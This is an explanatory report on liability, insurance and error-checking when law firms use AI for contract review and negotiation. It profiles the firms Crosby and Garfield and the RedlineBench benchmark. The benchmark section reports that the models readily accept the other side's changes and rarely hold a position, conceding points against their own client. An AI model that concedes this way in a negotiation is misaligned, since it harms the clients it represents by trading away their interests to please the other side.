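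Mistakes in deals can be expensive. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that nine of the 13 insurers surveyed had set aside money for at least one claim of more than $100 million in the past two years. Of the 15 claims of that size, only one appears to have come from litigation. EPIC attributes the largest losses to the amounts at stake, the complexity of the documents and the difficulty of reversing a completed transaction.

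These findings do not show that AI caused any of the large losses. The published results count the insurers that saw an increase, not the claims, so an insurer that went from no claims to one would count the same as one that went from five to 50. They also do not separate invented citations from contract errors. Conflicts of interest remain the largest cause of claims overall. EPIC sells insurance services to law firms, so it has some interest in drawing attention to new risks, but its figures come from senior claims executives, who are in the best position to know.

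The British market seems calmer. The *Solicitors' Professional Indemnity Insurance Market Report* (2026) from Lockton, also a broker, says that the number of claims is relatively stable and competition between insurers is strong, although the largest claims are growing, including those from corporate work.

### Questions, exclusions and controls

Insurers' questions about AI are still fairly basic. The risk management section of Marsh's form contains only one, on whether the firm has an AI policy, with a request for brief details. Burke describes the American renewal question as largely a "check-the-box inquiry". But some English firms face more questions. One owner told the Law Gazette that insurers wanted to know about policies, risk plans and staff use of AI. Lockton's *Law firm AI* suggests that insurers may also ask how a firm monitors its tools and obtains clients' consent. They may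 require a firm to promise that it has agreed with clients on limits to its liability.

None of these questions would reveal whether a firm checks the contracts in which its tool finds nothing, because a firm could have a good written policy and still accept every "not found". But an applicant for insurance in England must disclose anything that would influence a prudent insurer, even if the form has no question about it. Lockton thinks this may include the extent of a firm's AI use.

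Most American policies do not mention AI, according to brokers who spoke to Insurance Insider US in May 2026, but a few insurers have begun to exclude it. Hamilton introduced broad exclusions in 2024. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for any incident arising from AI, even if someone only alleges that the firm used it. Read literally, it would exclude the buyer's claim even if the main fault was a partner's decision not to read the largest contract. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover by changing definitions or adding application questions, which a firm could easily overlook at renewal.

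A malpractice policy without an AI exclusion may still not pay. Bassingthwaighte, the risk manager at ALPS, which insures lawyers, gives two reasons in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*. If a lawyer blindly relied on a tool, the insurer could argue that the lawyer never provided a professional service, which is what the policy covers. It could also treat the decision not to check the tool's work as an intentional act, which policies commonly exclude. Neither argument should succeed easily against a firm that tested its tool and carefully chose a sample to check, because those decisions are professional work. The firm's sampling records would then help it both against the client's claim and in any dispute with its insurer.

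English clients have more protection. Solicitors must carry insurance whose minimum terms cover "any civil liability" from their practice, so Lockton expects these policies to cover AI errors. Firms often buy cover above the compulsory amount, and its terms may be less generous.

These policies are generally claims-made, which means that the policy in force when the firm reports the claim pays. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that a claim can come long after the mistake. If a firm misses a clause in 2026 and the client sues in 2029, the 2029 policy applies. If an American firm's current policy does not mention AI, its insurer could add an exclusion by then.

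CNA's *Building a Safe and Practical Law Firm Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on the controls that insurers expect. The American insurer recommends that firms log prompts and outputs, investigate the cause of errors, and tell clients when AI materially affects the service. It also suggests comparing results with ground truth and tracking the rates of false negatives (missed clauses, in contract review) and false positives (clauses extracted wrongly).

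However, CNA also tells firms that all AI-generated content "must be fully verified" before it reaches a client. Checking every cell in a table of 30,000 would remove most of the tool's benefit. If a firm copied CNA's sentence into its policy and then checked only a sample, the buyer's lawyers could use the policy as evidence that the firm had broken its own rule. A policy that requires a named lawyer to approve a sampling plan for each bulk review would be easier to follow and defend. The guidance is general advice, not a condition of cover, so firms can adapt it.

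Burke expects firms without documented procedures to lose access to the best insurance terms within 12 to 18 months. Losing those terms may change firms' habits more than a single question on a form would.

### What the vendor will pay

Under the standard terms in Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026), a law firm that has to compensate its client would probably recover little of the money from Harvey, the company that sold it the tool. The agreement describes the service as "a research tool" and says its output "may contain errors and misstatements or may be incomplete".

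| Subject | Harvey's standard terms |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No promise that use of the service will be error-free |
| Performance | The service will materially match its documentation, and Harvey will provide it in a professional manner |
| Types of loss | Neither side pays for indirect or consequential loss, including lost profits and "other economic loss" |
| Maximum for most claims | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater |
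| Maximum for data breaches and breaches of confidentiality | Twice the 12 months' fees or $500,000, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity from Harvey | Claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property |

Suppose the law firm pays Harvey $600,000 a year and settles with the buyer for $3 million. The most the firm could normally recover from Harvey is $600,000, a fifth of the settlement. To get that, it would have to prove that Harvey broke a promise. A missed clause alone would not prove this, since the terms warn that output may be incomplete. Harvey could also argue that the settlement is the kind of economic loss the terms exclude. For preview features, Harvey's *Service Terms* lower the limit to $100,000.

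Harvey's published terms contain no accuracy guarantee. They do promise that the service will match its documentation, which could come close to a guarantee if the documentation specified a recall rate for each clause type. A large customer could ask for such a figure, but the two sides would have to agree on which contracts to test and how to score the results. Large firms can often negotiate software terms, so the agreements they sign may be more favorable to them than the published one.

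The buyer could try suing the vendor directly, although they have no contract. Slaughter and May notes that negligence often decides who is liable when there is no contract, but English courts are reluctant to make a company responsible for a stranger's purely financial losses. Strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault, is also unlikely to help. Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce does not expect it to cover software supplied as a service. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. A vendor whose customers are supposed to check the results has a good defence.

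So far, claimants seem to be pursuing the law firms. Testudo, a company that arranges insurance for AI risks, told Insurance Insider US that claimants are not naming legal AI vendors in negligence cases where a firm relied on AI output, because vendors pass the liability to the firm.

### Liability for leaving AI out

A firm can't remove the risk by refusing to use AI. The taskforce thinks a professional may be negligent for not using a tool that a competent colleague would have used. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents.

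The solicitor in that example is working on a court case, and the fault is failing to raise the option. But the auditor's position is close to that of a law firm that reads only 100 of a target's 1,000 contracts because the buyer will not pay for more. If the buyer later loses a customer because of a clause in one of the other 900, it could argue that a tool would have found the clause at little extra cost.

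Causation would be easier to prove in this claim than in a claim that the firm should have taken a random sample. A tool with 95% recall would probably have found the clause, whereas a random sample of 106 contracts probably would not have included it. The buyer would have more trouble proving a breach, since it had agreed to a review of only 100 contracts. It would need expert evidence that competent firms were already offering AI review for deals of this kind. As Browne Jacobson notes, what counts as reasonable care changes as tools become common, so the same decision could be acceptable in 2024 and negligent in 2028.

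So far, only the use of AI appears to have led to claims. The increase EPIC's insurers reported was in AI-related claims, and none of the published accounts describes a client suing because its lawyers did not use AI. Vos wrote in July that few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts. A firm can reduce both risks by letting the client choose how the 900 contracts are handled and recording the decision. The client could leave them unread, have a tool review them with an agreed sample, or pay lawyers to read them all.

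## Crosby and Garfield: law firms built on AI

Under Harvey's standard terms, a law firm bears nearly all the cost of a clause that the tool misses. Some founders have instead set up law firms that use AI to do the legal work and answer for any errors. Crosby, in New York, negotiates commercial contracts. Garfield, in the English town of Tunbridge Wells, recovers unpaid debts and does not review contracts, but its founder has publicly described how he planned to move from checking every document to checking a sample.

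### How Crosby handles a contract

Ryan Daniels, a lawyer, and John Sarihan, an engineer, began work on Crosby in 2024. American rules generally stop outside investors from owning a law firm, so Crosby is two entities. Daniels explains in Artificial Lawyer's *The Crosby Story* (2026) that the law firm advises clients, and a separate company with outside investors sells the firm software and services such as invoicing. Nearly everything known about Crosby's work comes from its founders or investors, and no outsider appears to have published a check of their figures.

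Clients send Crosby contracts by email or the messaging service Slack. Most are non-disclosure agreements, data processing agreements and master service agreements, which set the general terms between a supplier and a customer. Software rates each contract by urgency and assigns it to a lawyer. Other software suggests changes, assesses those proposed by the other side, and drafts comments that explain Crosby's position. The founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours* that AI writes these comments well, and that a good explanation can save a round of negotiation. AI has more trouble with small differences in wording, such as "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable", which lawyers treat as different standards.

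It is less clear what Crosby's lawyers check. According to Lux Capital's *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*, the software flags the trickier changes for a lawyer. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future*, a senior lawyer reviews and signs off on the document. Daniels wrote in July 2026 that "our lawyers review every single work output", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby to Insure Its Agents for Legal Liability* (2026). All three accounts could be true if a lawyer opens every contract and concentrates on the flagged clauses. Crosby does not appear to have said whether the lawyer also reads the unflagged clauses, where any problem the software missed would be.

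The 2025 figures below come mainly from Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*, and most of the 2026 figures come from Daniels's interview in Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | Median of 58 minutes | Two to four hours (Daniels), typically under an hour (Lux Capital) |
| Volume | 1,000 contracts every three weeks | Almost 30,000 deals since the firm began |
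| Lawyer's time per contract | Often 30 minutes, with hopes of three to five | No figure published |
| Price | Fixed fee per document | Fixed fee per deal |
| Errors or corrections | No figure published | No figure published |

Crosby has moved on to more complex agreements, which may explain the longer turnaround that Daniels gives. The last row matters most to a client. Sarihan has said that language models reach 90% with almost no effort and that getting to 99% is extremely difficult, but he was talking about the models in general, not a measured error rate at Crosby.

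### A negotiation in four turns

Crosby has published much more about how general-purpose models perform without its lawyers. RedlineBench, the negotiation test it built with micro1, came out in June 2026. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026), the test treats negotiation as "a sequence of judgment calls".

In the test, a young company called AgentCo sells HR software to a much larger customer. The first negotiation starts from the customer's standard contract and the second from AgentCo's. In the third, the deal is about ten times larger, AgentCo has to win it, and the customer sends a services agreement that doesn't suit software. The two sides take four alternating turns. At each turn, lawyers marked up the draft and wrote criteria for a good response. Several lawyers opened each negotiation independently, so the criteria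 don't depend on one person's style.

A model took over at a given turn with the draft as the lawyers had left it, a description of the deal and its own side's playbook. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether its markup met each criterion. micro1 reports these results:

| | Overall score | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Changes per draft | Average length of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 27.0 | 510 characters |
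| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 58.8% | 21.6 | 318 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 52.2% | 15.1 | 518 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 58.8% | 10.8 | 464 characters |
| Lawyers | – | – | – | 29.5 | 101 characters |

Every model did worst on the first turn, when it had a clean draft and had to decide what to raise. The lawyers agreed with one another most on that turn, so differences in their taste do not easily explain the low scores. The models did better once the other side's changes showed where the disputes were.

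The models were also poor at holding a position. They passed 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting it. The gap was widest in the third negotiation, where the instructions favoured agreement, but it was also large in the other two. All four models scored above 80% on "deal-closing orientation", though micro1 warns that this largely reflects their habit of agreeing.

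Lawyers usually altered a few words at a time, while the models tended to replace whole passages. A supervisor checking a replaced passage has to compare all of it with the original to find out what the model changed.

RedlineBench did not score a separate group of lawyers. They might also have fallen well short of 100%, though lawyers beat every tool on redlining in the Vals study. Crosby sells the combination of lawyers and AI, so it benefits from a finding that models still need lawyers. One month after the benchmark came out, Daniels wrote that agents had improved so much that lawyers would not need to review every output in future. Crosby's own system, which can draw on its clients' past contracts and preferences, may justify that confidence, but Crosby has published scores only for other companies' models, the best of which met half the criteria.

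### Why a sample reveals less about a negotiation

Two lawyers will nearly always agree on whether a tool has extracted the right governing law clause, because the answer is in the contract. But Daniels says that three or four lawyers at Crosby could reasonably disagree about how to answer a proposed change, and that lawyers disagree more as they become more senior.

This makes it hard even to count errors. Suppose two lawyers independently review the same 100 markups. Each objects to 20, but they both object to only 10. The error rate is 10% if both lawyers must object for a markup to count as an error, 20% if the firm relies on either lawyer alone, and 30% if one objection is enough. A larger sample would make each figure more precise but wouldn't determine which one to use.

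The right answer also depends on the rest of the deal. A supplier might accept a higher liability cap in return for a longer contract, so a reviewer who looks only at the cap would mistake a good trade for an error. A cap that suits a small trial may be far too risky in a contract that covers millions of customer records. A sample of sensible decisions on caps is therefore weaker evidence of how the next contract will be handled than a sample of correct expiry dates.

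Bad concessions are also hard to spot. If the software accepts a change it should have resisted, or fails to raise an issue, the draft has no markup there to alert a reviewer. A quick signature does not prove that the software negotiated well, because the other side signs fastest when it gets what it wants.

Firms can still check part of this work directly. If a client's playbook rules out unlimited liability, a reviewer can sample signed contracts and count how many allow it. For work that can't be checked this way, Sarihan suggests training a model to match one particular lawyer, since one person is more consistent than a group. The firm could then measure how closely the model matches that lawyer, but a close match would include any habit of conceding too much.

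### Garfield's plan to check less over time

Garfield's work is much easier to check. The client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is out of time and the debtor appears solvent. It then drafts a reminder, a formal demand and, if necessary, the court documents for a claim of up to £10,000. The founder, Philip Young, says in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that the client supplies the facts and the system supplies the knowledge of procedure.

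The SRA, the solicitors' regulator, spent eight months examining the firm and licensed it on 14 March 2025. In its announcement, the SRA says it sought reassurance that Garfield had processes for checking the quality of its work. It describes four main safeguards:

- Garfield would oversee claims more closely in the first phase after launch.
- The client must approve every step.
- The system cannot propose case law, where the risk of invented material is high.
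- Named solicitors are responsible for all its output, and the firm must carry insurance.

Young, an experienced litigator, said that at launch he was following live claims and looking at every document the system generated. He planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results, but gave no date for the change, no error rate that would trigger it and no sample size. The SRA's announcement mentions the extra oversight at launch but not the sampling, so it is unclear whether the regulator specifically approved the sampling.

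The ban on case law prevents the invented citations that have often embarrassed other law firms in court, and it limits Garfield little because most small debt claims depend on the facts. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a plumber, for example, can see that a letter states the wrong amount but probably can't tell whether it follows the court's rules.

Garfield's prices help explain why full checking could only be temporary. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim. If a solicitor's time cost the firm a hypothetical £60 an hour, £2 would pay for two minutes of checking and £7.50 for seven and a half, with nothing left for other expenses.

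Since then, neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have announced that sampling has begun or published the results of the full checks. Garfield's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* contains only general licence conditions and sets no rate of checking. It also names Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance. The person who decides when the firm can check less is therefore also responsible for its legal standards. This is common in small firms, but it leaves nobody inside the firm to challenge the decision.

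### Sixty hours of checking a day

Suppose a firm sends out 300 contracts a day and a lawyer spends 12 minutes checking each one:

300 × 12 minutes = 3,600 minutes = 60 hours

A lawyer who can check carefully for six hours a day gets through 30 contracts, so the firm needs ten lawyers. If it has only one, that lawyer can read a tenth of the contracts properly or spend 72 seconds on each. The table uses invented figures to compare some alternatives.

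| Approach | Contracts a lawyer reads | Hours a day | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything for 12 minutes | 300 | 60 | 10 |
| Read everything for 5 minutes | 300 | 25 | 5 |
| Limit the software's task on 150 simple contracts, which then take 4 minutes each | 300 | 40 | 7 |
| Read the 60 contracts the software flags and a random 24 of the others | 84 | 16.8 | 3 |

A firm could, for example, limit the software to comparing non-disclosure agreements with a fixed list of terms and leave all other changes to a lawyer. This saves less time than selective review, but a lawyer still sees every contract.

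The number of lawyers Crosby needs depends heavily on how long each contract takes. In 2025 it handled about 67 contracts per working day. At 30 minutes each, they took about 33 hours of lawyers' time, or the work of six lawyers under the same assumption. At five minutes each, the top of the range Daniels hoped for, one lawyer could have handled them all.

Selective review lets more errors through. Suppose 15 of the 300 contracts contain a serious error and the software flags nine of them. The other six are among the 240 unflagged contracts, and a random sample of 24 will include fewer than one of them on average. Even if the lawyers catch every error in the contracts they review, about five faulty contracts go out each day.

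The random 24 are still worth reading because they show the firm how common errors are. Over 20 working days, lawyers would read 480 of these contracts and find about 12 errors. The firm could then estimate that 2.5% of its unflagged contracts are faulty, with a plausible range of about 1.3% to 4.3%. A buyer's lawyers, who review one set of contracts for one deal, can rarely gather this much evidence.

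The same volume would help a firm decide when to stop reading every contract. If 300 contracts contain no serious error, the arithmetic used earlier for the ABA's example puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. This firm could check that many in a day, but at that rate three faulty contracts a day might still get through. Ten days without a serious error would lower the bound to 0.1%, or about six contracts a month. But if only three of the 300 daily contracts were agreements to buy data, the firm would need 100 days to see 300 of them. It should therefore reduce checking separately for each type of contract, and return to full checks when someone changes the model or a sample contains a serious error. Neither Crosby nor Garfield has published a rule of this kind.

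### The fee and the person checking

A firm that builds its own software has an advantage in correcting it. When a Crosby lawyer changes the AI's draft, the company can use the correction to improve the next one, whereas a vendor often can't see what its customers changed. Crosby's engineers, researchers and lawyers also meet three times a week to discuss every review that took more than about two hours. These meetings should help them find where the software wastes lawyers' time, but are less likely to help them find contracts that someone approved too quickly, so it would be useful to discuss a few randomly chosen fast reviews too.

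Responsibility for errors is also clearer. Crosby says it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for all its work, so a client with a complaint does not have to work out whether the tool or the lawyer was at fault. Garfield has named solicitors who are similarly accountable.

The fixed fee, however, puts pressure on the lawyers who check the contracts. A firm that bills by the hour earns more when a lawyer spends another ten minutes on a contract, but Crosby loses money. Daniels says he wanted a strong incentive to reduce the human time spent on each task, and the whole company reviews the average time every week. He admits that lawyers came to feel they were working for the AI and that it was constantly pushing them to go faster. Crosby responded by letting them request their next contract instead of having it assigned automatically, and tell the software which work suited them.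 These changes give lawyers more control over their day, but the company still wants them to spend less time on each task.

Review time can fall because the software has improved or because lawyers have begun to trust it too much, and the weekly figure is the same either way. Planting errors for lawyers to find would help show the cause. If they took half as long and still caught the same share of those errors, the time saved would be genuine.

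Charging per deal also puts pressure on Crosby's lawyers to finish quickly. Daniels argues that a firm paid for each round of negotiation would profit from being stubborn, while Crosby profits from getting the contract signed in as few rounds as possible. That suits a client who mainly wants to close the sale. But a firm can also save a round by conceding a point, and RedlineBench found that models already concede too much. The lawyer has a few minutes to resist both the software's tendency to concede and the firm's financial interest in finishing quickly, for a client who will probably be pleased with a fast signature.

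Clients are poorly placed to notice poor legal work. Daniels himself says that even a sophisticated chief executive often needs an expert to judge its quality. He reports that only one company has declined to continue after a trial of Crosby. This is good evidence that clients like the service, but it doesn't show much about the quality of the terms they signed. The risk of a malpractice claim should encourage care, but that risk is distant, while the firm pays for lawyers' time every week.

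Outside measurement may come from insurers. In July 2026 Crosby announced that it wanted professional liability insurance for its AI agents so that they could work without a lawyer's review, and that it would work with auditors, regulators and bar associations on how to test them. An insurer covering contracts that no lawyer had read would have good reason to demand figures that Crosby's clients have not seen, starting with how often the firm's lawyers now change the software's draft. Crosby had not named an insurer when Artificial Lawyer reported the plan. Insurance would not remove the lawyers' duties, and the plan could conflict with California's new law against delegating the practice of law to generative AI.
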